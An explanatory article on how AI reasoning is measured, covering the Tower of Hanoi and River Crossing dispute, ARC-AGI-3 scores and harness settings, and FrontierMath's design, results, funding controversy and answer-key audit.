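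Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. But River Crossing also offers more choices at each move, while the Tower of Hanoi has a simple method that determines every move, so the model may have failed because River Crossing is harder rather than because it is less familiar.

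### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiment. One objection was that writing out every move takes too much space. Lawsen estimated about 10 tokens per move, and quoted a model that stopped partway through a long solution "to avoid making this too long". The table uses that estimate and adds the chance of a flawless solution for two hypothetical models, one that gets each move right 99% of the time and one that does so 99.9% of the time:

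| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the move list | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could list the solution for 13 disks or more. But the limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit. Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that the mistakes came long before the end. On ten disks, the first illegal move usually came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves in the solution.

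Lawsen also found that River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved when the boat holds three people, yet the experiment marked models as failing them. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They maintain that their conclusion stands because most models were already failing at three pairs.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, instead of a list of moves. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says the trials were too few for firm statistics. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is weak evidence that they could work out a new one, because Tower of Hanoi programs are a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues give much the same reason for not allowing tools. They compare their test to an exam that makes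 students do integration by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students understand integration.

### What the replications found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out output length as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Performance got worse when two copies of the model took turns, and the copies often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

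The River Crossing results were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four people, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle takes many moves but is easy, because the solver can have two pairs row over and one pair row back, and repeat this until everyone is across. The smaller one has very few valid solutions, and none follows such a simple pattern. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

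A small, constant chance of error on each move could partly explain why models fail on the Tower of Hanoi even when they know the method. It would produce a collapse much like the one in Apple's results. At 99% accuracy per move, a model's success rate falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight, although its ability to choose the next move hasn't changed. It would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, close to what Shojaee and colleagues saw on ten disks. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier on 12 disks than on ten, or why the models produced less reasoning as the puzzles got harder.

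Shojaee and colleagues reject one version of this explanation. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so that it always picked the most likely token, and its accuracy still collapsed. That rules out unlucky random choices as the cause, but a model can still make mistakes without random sampling.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models execute a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the matching numbers. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

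The models' accuracy also got worse as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, so errors led to further errors. Reasoning models did not have this problem. They could also carry out far more steps in a single turn:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no chain of thought | fewer than 4 |
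| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | over 2,100 |

A small gain in accuracy per step can make a large difference here. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point lets the model complete a task ten times longer, but would barely change its score on a test of short questions.

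Careful design can also prevent errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested MAKER, a system built from language models, on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves.

Newer models still fail suddenly on some puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro got past level 3, and it failed at level 5. Models that did well on one puzzle did not necessarily do well on the others.

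Utsho and colleagues interpret the sudden drops as evidence of pattern matching, arguing that a model that genuinely reasons should get worse gradually. But their paper gives the formula for accumulating errors, which produces a sudden drop however the model chooses each step. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence that the models' skills are narrow.

### Known problems in a new form

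A tester can also keep a known problem and change how it looks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) did this with a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi by numbering the disks at random instead of by size, so that a memorised list of moves would no longer work. Accuracy collapsed on long sequences of moves, as in Apple's study, and closely followed the curve expected from small errors adding up. The models therefore weren't just reproducing a memorised solution, though they may still have learned the general method from examples.

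Results are harder to interpret when a test changes the wording of mathematics problems. ContextMATH, a test from January 2026, puts AIME and MATH-500 problems into new settings and measures how far scores drop. A drop might mean that a model had relied on the original wording, but the new version may also be harder because the solver first has to work out the mathematics from a story. For example, the AIME 2025 problem about number bases would be harder for anyone if it were rewritten as a story about packing crates, even with the same answer.

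Comparing old and new exams would help separate these causes. If models had memorised the original problems, rewording should lower scores most on exams held before their training ended. If the stories were just harder than the originals, rewording should lower scores about as much on newer exams.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 goes further, using turn-based games that come without stated rules or a stated goal. ARC Prize announced the 135-game test on 25 March 2026. Later levels of a game build on what players learned in earlier ones. At least two people without special training completed every game.

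The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes. For each level, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions with the median among people who completed that level. A model that tries everything until something works therefore scores badly.

In the first results on ARC-AGI-3's games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May. GPT-5.5 was solving 85% of ARC-AGI-2 at about the same time, so most of its skill on those grid puzzles had not carried over to the games.

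ARC Prize went through 160 replays to find out why. Its analysts used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with the right strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. They found three common problems:

- The models noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined them to copy the target pattern.
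- They mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout.
- They finished a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model kept to its false theory and failed.

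Knowledge from training hindered the models, because they wrongly compared the games to ones they knew and spent their moves testing the wrong rules. This is the clearest sign of the problem that critics of reasoning models describe.

Scores then rose within months. The table gives results in ARC Prize's standard harness and in its Provider Adapter, which keeps a model's hidden reasoning between moves:

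| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

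The December figures come from Faisal, who calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model to reach 100%.

### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI first raised the gap between the two columns as a complaint. In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness was making OpenAI's models lose information between moves. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

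OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as many tokens. This casts some doubt on what the earlier replays showed. ARC Prize had criticised GPT-5.5 for repeatedly reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, but a model might do that if it couldn't remember its previous answer.

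News reports compared the new score with the wrong figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with its official score of 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. But the 38.3% was for the public games, where Sol had already scored 13.3% in the standard harness. The improvement was therefore about threefold, and OpenAI's test doesn't establish which of the two models was better.

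François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder quotes him as ruling out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowing general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

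ARC Prize now publishes both results because they measure different things. The standard harness compares all models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to cope with those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% was also the best result from six effort settings, and a draft of OpenAI's announcement had given 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's result at maximum effort.

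The higher score is a fair measure of whether models can learn something unfamiliar. The adapter gives the model no information about the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The lower score also measures how well a model chooses what to write down for later, which GPT-6 Astra was much worse at.

Memory was also important in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, which Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics processor. Its agents tested ideas with short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. The entry didn't retrain its model on the test games, so anything the agents learned about a game was in those files or in the model's context.

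### Comparison with people

GPT-6 Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of game levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than models, even after models could finish the games. It set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles.

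Beating the median is meaningful because the median covers only people who completed the level. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score about 48%. But the comparison counts only moves, so a model can write thousands of tokens before each action without losing points, while ARC Prize's human participants had no scratch pad.

The games may also have become more familiar by September. ARC Prize had published 25 of them, and people and AI systems had played over a million games by May. Developers could have trained models on similar games, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the grid puzzles. Nobody has shown that they did this for the games, and each hidden game has its own rules. Still, scores took about four months to rise from under 1% to almost 100%, and the high score is weaker evidence of general learning than it would have been on the day the test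 came out.

OpenAI presented the 99.9% score as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but disagreed that it marked the start of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove this. The games have a narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed goal. Much real work has none of these features. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The organisation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than discovering rules that someone else wrote.

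## What does FrontierMath ask, and how far had models got by the end of 2025?

FrontierMath demands a great deal of specialised knowledge, which the designers of the ARC-AGI tests avoided as far as they could. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) of Epoch AI introduced the test in *FrontierMath* in November 2024, when leading models scored over 90% on GSM8K and MATH. None of the six models they tested, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, solved more than 2% of the problems. A little over a year later, the best models solved about 40% of the base set.

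### The original problem set

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the first problems, including professors, IMO question writers and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as an exact whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. Other mathematicians reviewed the problems for errors, ambiguity and difficulty. They also looked for shortcuts, because Epoch AI wanted the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics to be below 1%.

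Two Fields medallists, Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, looked at some of the research-level problems. Gowers said they were outside his area and he had no idea how to solve them. Tao thought that, in the near term, solving them would take either an expert in the field or a graduate student in a related area using AI and algebra software.

The base set had 300 problems by February 2025. According to Epoch AI, about 20% were at undergraduate level (Tier 1), 40% at graduate level (Tier 2) and 40% at research level (Tier 3). Scientific American reports that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the questions by April, and that Elliot Glazer, the mathematician running the project, then moved on to a harder fourth tier.

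To finish Tier 4, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day meeting. It asked each of them to bring a problem that depended on a technique from their own research, then work with colleagues in nearby fields to make it harder for current AI systems. The finished tier has 50 problems, which can take experts weeks to solve.

The original version, v1, had 350 problems. Epoch AI published ten base problems and two Tier 4 problems as samples, and scored models on the other 290 base problems and 48 Tier 4 problems. OpenAI, which paid for the work, has access to many of the unpublished problems.

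### A problem about sorting

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes how a model solved a variant of one of the public problems. The problem defines a function and asks for a certain quantity, and the solver has to recognise both. The function is the stack-sorting map, which rearranges a list of numbers. It puts the numbers on a stack one at a time, but before adding a number it moves any smaller numbers on top of the stack to the output. When no numbers are left to add, it empties the stack from the top. Here is what it does to the list 3 1 4 2:

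| Next number | Moved to the output | Stack, bottom to top | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 3 | – |
| 1 | – | 3 1 | – |
| 4 | 1, then 3 | 4 | 1 3 |
| 2 | – | 4 2 | 1 3 |
| None left | 2, then 4 | empty | 1 3 2 4 |

The quantity involves descents, places where a number comes just before a smaller one. The output 1 3 2 4 has one descent, from 3 to 2. A solver then needs a formula that Defant published in 2020, or has to derive it again. The rest is a straightforward calculation.

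Trying every possible ordering of a list works only for short lists. Ten numbers have about 3.6 million orderings, which a computer can check quickly, but 20 numbers have more than two quintillion. Blind guessing is also hopeless when answers are as large as 281,718,171,540, the correct answer to one public problem as Epoch AI first worded it.

An informed guess can still produce the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think sometimes recalled Defant's formula for the sorting problem, though in one case it cited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating the quantity for short lists and extending the pattern. The same kind of reasoning fails on the regions of a circle, but here the pattern happened to continue. Epoch AI designs the real test problems to resist this approach and considers the sorting problem easier than the problems it wants even in the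 lower tiers. GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy also solved it, but no model solved it every time.

### Running the test

Epoch AI's harness lets a model run Python programs before it submits its answer as a Python function. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the full prompt. Each program, like the submitted function, can run for at most 30 seconds, and nothing defined in one program carries over to the next. A wrong answer scores zero, the same as no answer, so guessing can't lower the score when a model can't solve a problem.

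The limit per problem rose from 100,000 tokens to a million on 13 November 2025. Strong models had increasingly been reaching the old limit. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scored 25% under the old limit and exceeded it on 3% of the problems. With a limit of a million tokens, it scored 29% and never reached the limit.

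The old limit had cut GPT-5 off on about nine problems, but the score rose by about twelve, so some of the gain must have come from problems on which the model had stayed within the limit. It may have worked more thoroughly with more room, or just been luckier. Raising the effort setting from medium to high under the old limit had added only two points.

### The record on v1

These are the main scores up to the end of 2025:

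| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | – | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | about 20% | – | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (medium effort) | 29% | – | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 31.0% | 12.5% | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
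| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 40.3% | 14.6% | OpenAI |

OpenAI ran these tests in its own harness, giving its models a Python tool and maximum effort. It had also run its earlier tests of o3 itself. Epoch AI says its o3 results may have differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more test-time compute or a different set of problems.

Deep Think had no programming interface, so four people typed the problems into Google's Gemini app over several days. They accepted answers that were clearly right but in the wrong format, which raised Deep Think's score on the base set by about three points. Google commissioned this evaluation, but Epoch AI kept control of what it published.

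GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by only about seven problems on the base set. Epoch AI marked ten of Gemini's answers wrong because the requests failed even after at least ten retries each, so the two models could easily be equally good. The gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, about 27 problems in OpenAI's own tests, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Tier 4 has 48 problems, each worth about two percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine and GPT-5.2 solved seven, and the standard error on Gemini's score is six points, or about three problems. Epoch AI's result for GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting was 17%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. That is one more problem than OpenAI reported. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grader and credited GPT-5.2 with an extra problem, which may explain the whole difference.

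An earlier comparison shows how much a single run's result can depend on luck. In October 2025, Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems by hand into three of the most expensive systems then on sale, all with web search and code tools. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) and Deep Think five, while Grok 4 Heavy did worse. In a second run, using the standard harness, GPT-5 Pro again solved six problems, but not the same six, bringing its total across the two runs to eight. At that point, all models together had solved only nine of the 48 problems, a total that Gemini 3 Pro matched in a single run a month later.

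### What repeated runs could solve

If a model can solve a problem occasionally, its successors may well learn to solve it reliably. Epoch AI therefore measured how many of the 290 base problems models could solve with many attempts. It ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times, and also graded 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web. The last column shows what GPT-5 would have scored if it had had the same 29% chance of solving every problem:

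| Attempts | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5 if all problems were equally hard for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% | almost 100% |
| 32 | 46% | – | almost 100% |

GPT-5's real results rose far more slowly than the figures in the last column because it almost always solved some problems and almost never solved others. Extra attempts helped only with the small group in between.

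GPT-5's score on FrontierMath rose by less each time the number of attempts doubled. Going from one attempt to two added 5.4 points, and going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Each gain was about one point smaller than the one before, so Epoch AI expected another doubling to add about half a point and GPT-5 to level off below 50%. Earlier research on other tests had suggested that each doubling adds about the same number of points. If that had held on FrontierMath, a model would eventually solve every problem.

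As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none. This rules out the possibility that GPT-5 could solve many more problems with just a few more tries, but it can't show that a problem is impossible for the model. If GPT-5 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail all 132 attempts, including the earlier 32, about 88% of the time.

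Epoch AI then combined these results with every other run it had, 127 in all:

| Group of runs | Solved at least once | Problems no other group solved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 16 runs | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5, 32 runs | 46% | 1 |
| Various models in Epoch AI's standard tests, 52 runs | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini, 20 runs | 33% | 1 |
| Other experiments, 6 runs | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 run | 29% | 2 |

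Together, the models had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Of those, 140 had each been solved by models from at least two groups, so models from different companies were mostly good at the same things. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, which Epoch AI attributes to its web search. Some problems require obscure knowledge that a solver can look up and adapt. Deep Think also had web search, which may be why a single run solved two problems that no other model had.

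Epoch AI estimated how many of the problems the models of October 2025 could solve with unlimited attempts. It started from the 57% and added about 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It had no good way to extrapolate for the other models, so it assumed that they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent, about 6 points. That gives a ceiling of about 70%. Epoch AI also assumed that up to 10% of the problems were faulty, which left around 20% that were sound but that these models could not solve.

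Epoch AI acknowledges that the ceiling is a rough guess. It assumes that different models' future successes would never overlap, which probably makes it too high, but progress could also continue very slowly without ever stopping. The assumption about faulty problems was much too optimistic. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so some that had seemed too hard probably just had the wrong answer in the key.

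The study also helps in interpreting later scores. A model that scored 57% by solving exactly the problems that at least one of the 127 runs had solved would be far more reliable than any model of October 2025, but it would not have solved anything new. If many of the problems it solved were ones that none of those runs had solved, the same score would mean that AI could do mathematics it couldn't do before.

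GPT-5.2's 40.3% on the base set fits either account. It solved slightly more problems in one run than GPT-5 had in four runs, but OpenAI didn't say which ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives more detail on GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored a record 31% on that tier in January 2026. It solved 11 of the 13 problems that models had already solved at least once, and four that none had. Most of its score therefore came from problems already within models' reach, but no single model had previously solved more than nine.

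### The human competition

A FrontierMath score is hard to interpret without human scores to compare it with. In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for about 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team.

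The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams scored between 13% and 26%. About 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. o4-mini, at medium effort, solved five problems (22%), which beat the average team by less than one problem. At least one team had also solved each of those five.

The average human score is probably too low for a fair comparison with a model's single attempt because no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects, and the combined score is probably too high because it gives people up to eight attempts at each problem. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score for the competition would be 20–30%.

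The competition was also harder than FrontierMath as a whole, since 70% of its problems came from Tier 3, compared with 40% of the base set. Epoch AI adjusted for this by weighting the scores from each tier to match the full test. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%, so Epoch AI suggested a human baseline of 30–50%.

The same adjustment gives o4-mini about 37%, but it scored 19% on the full test. The competition's easier problems were probably easier than others in their tiers, which would make the human estimate too high as well. Other features of the competition, such as limited time, could have made it too low. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while a typical problem takes a specialist hours. o4-mini needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem, so people would probably have gained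 more from extra time.

The organisers had also chosen problems that needed less background or suited the people taking part. This made sense for comparing reasoning, but the full test isn't tailored in this way and covers far more fields than any one mathematician knows. The result is best read as a comparison between o4-mini and small teams with limited time. It gives little idea of what a specialist could do with a week to work on a problem in their own field. Epoch AI expected models to clearly exceed the 30–50% range by the end of 2025, but GPT-5.2 scored 40.3%, in the middle of that range.

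### What kind of difficulty remained

Models did not usually fail for lack of knowledge. Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 chains of thought, supplied by OpenAI, from o3-mini's attempts at FrontierMath problems. All of them found the model extremely knowledgeable. It could often find the right theorem even when the problem's author had deliberately hidden which one was needed.

But about three-quarters of the model's chains of thought contained invented or incorrectly recalled material, often terms and formulas. Only about 18% of the wrong solutions were very close to correct. In one of these, on a problem about splitting numbers into sums, the only step left was to add up the results.

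The model also reasoned informally. It ran quick experiments, found a pattern and moved on without trying to prove it. In one case it guessed a correct general statement and used it, unproven, to get the right answer. A substantial minority of the 13 correct solutions skipped some of the intended reasoning in this way. Several reviewers also saw little originality. One noted that the model tried a few favourite ideas and made no real progress once they failed. This reviewer would have expected more creative attempts from a professional in combinatorics.

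These comments apply to a model from early 2025, but the stronger Deep Think had some of the same weaknesses. It solved about half of the Tier 1 problems and fewer in each higher tier. Epoch AI compared its results with the difficulty ratings that problem writers had given their own base problems. The correlation between success and difficulty was −0.24 for precise calculation and −0.22 for background knowledge. For creativity it was only −0.09, which could be due to chance.

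This could mean that Deep Think was creative enough for the test. Epoch AI thinks it more likely that the model knew enough not to need creativity, since a solver who has read more has less to invent. One contributor believed that a formula in his problem had never appeared anywhere, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. But all three correlations are weak, and dozens of authors can't easily rate creativity on the same scale.

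Epoch AI chose a problem from the 2024 IMO as one that background knowledge would hardly help with. A snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. Whenever the snail meets a monster, it starts again, remembering where it has been. Solvers must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees the snail gets across. Trying one column after another could take 2,023 attempts, but choosing the path cleverly reduces this to three.

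Deep Think tried the problem ten times. It gave the correct answer, 3, in four attempts, each time with a completely wrong argument, and answered 2,022 in another four. It would have scored 40% on a test that checked only answers, as FrontierMath does, and zero on one that required proofs. The problem had been public for over a year, so the correct answer may even have come from the model's training data.

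Mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems have described similar strengths and weaknesses. Jonathan Novak, whose problem Deep Think solved, said that the model used the method he had in mind, and that a large class of problems can be solved by essentially the same argument. Jay Pantone judged the models' solutions to two of his problems valid, but they relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have avoided much of the work on another problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

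Shortcuts like these fail when the obvious pattern is wrong. One problem was still unsolved in January 2026, and its author thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it. When he met the same problem in his own research, he had to find a proof, and the truth turned out to be more subtle.

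## How far can FrontierMath scores be trusted, and where do they stand now?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know this when they took the work. The first four versions of Epoch AI's paper on the test did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, while no earlier model had scored above 2%. A new version of the paper, dated the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

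### The funding dispute

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, brought the arrangement wide attention in January 2025. Epoch AI had told contributors to keep their problems off online tools such as Overleaf and not to email about them. The post's author believed that most contributors had therefore expected the problems to stay private and only Epoch AI to run the test.

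Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to all of them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

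Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. The contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It had told some of them, but not systematically.

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. The economist Paul Romer wrote that OpenAI had "secretly paid" for the test and got privileged access in return (Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). Others doubted o3's score. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly (Meyer, 2025, in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

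Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. A contributor answered that even a written promise would be hard to check. Other commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. It can test many small or half-trained models on the problems to see which training methods work best and keep those, which it couldn't do with only an occasional score from Epoch AI.

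OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. It said it had fixed the training data long before it downloaded the problems. This later seemed plausible to meemi, who wrote the LessWrong post, because only about three months passed between the start of work on the test and the announcement of o3 (*All of meemi's Comments + Replies*). This timing argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's later models, since the company had the problems throughout their development.

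### What the held-out problems show

If access to the solutions helps OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems OpenAI has solutions for than on held-out problems. Nobody could make this comparison for o3 at the time because the held-out set was still in development, according to Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician. Besiroglu had written as if it already existed. Glazer personally believed o3's score was legitimate.

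In 2026, Epoch AI published the comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro on v1:

| | Problems with solutions shared | Score | Problems with solutions held out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

On Tier 4, the model did much better on the held-out problems, for which OpenAI has neither the wording nor the solutions. On Tiers 1–3, it did 10 points better on the shared problems, with a standard error of almost 8 points. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro's results from October 2025 don't suggest an advantage on shared problems either. Of the eight Tier 4 problems it had solved, five were held out, while an even spread would give three or four.

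These comparisons can rule out only a large advantage. The result on Tiers 1–3 is compatible with any advantage from zero to about 25 points. The comparison is also bad at detecting the indirect use that commenters worried about, because a training method chosen for its results on the shared problems would probably improve results on the held-out ones too.

Better evidence came in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on both parts of the test. When Epoch AI tests Anthropic's models, Anthropic receives the problems but not the solutions. A company can therefore reach first place without the access OpenAI had, though that access may have helped OpenAI.

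### Why o3-mini had two scores

In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at high effort and with a Python tool, solved 32% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the same model at high effort and got 11%. Its later score for o3 was also much lower than OpenAI's 25%. Epoch AI suggested that differences in the harness, the test-time compute and the choice of problems might explain both gaps. OpenAI had used a November 2024 version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

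The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap for o3-mini. A score of 11% on 290 problems is about 32 correct answers. Even if all 32 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, the model would have scored only 18% on them.

The harness and the amount of computation probably mattered more. Glazer noted that OpenAI's announcement included a second, much lower score for o3-mini, of 10% or less. He had also read the extremely long chains of thought from the high-scoring run, where the model used the extra length to recheck its reasoning and catch many of its mistakes. Epoch AI's harness at the time stopped a model at 100,000 tokens.

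The o3 score that OpenAI announced in December 2024 was for a preview, which may also have differed from the model it released in April 2025.

OpenAI's o3-mini score therefore measured how well its researchers could make the model perform with their own tools and a large compute budget, while Epoch AI's was closer to what a customer could expect. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not reach the higher score.

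### The 2026 audit

Errors in the answer key were a bigger problem than OpenAI's access. When Besiroglu and colleagues launched the test, they had a random sample of the problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 5%, which they considered comparable to other major tests. A year later, Epoch AI allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems.

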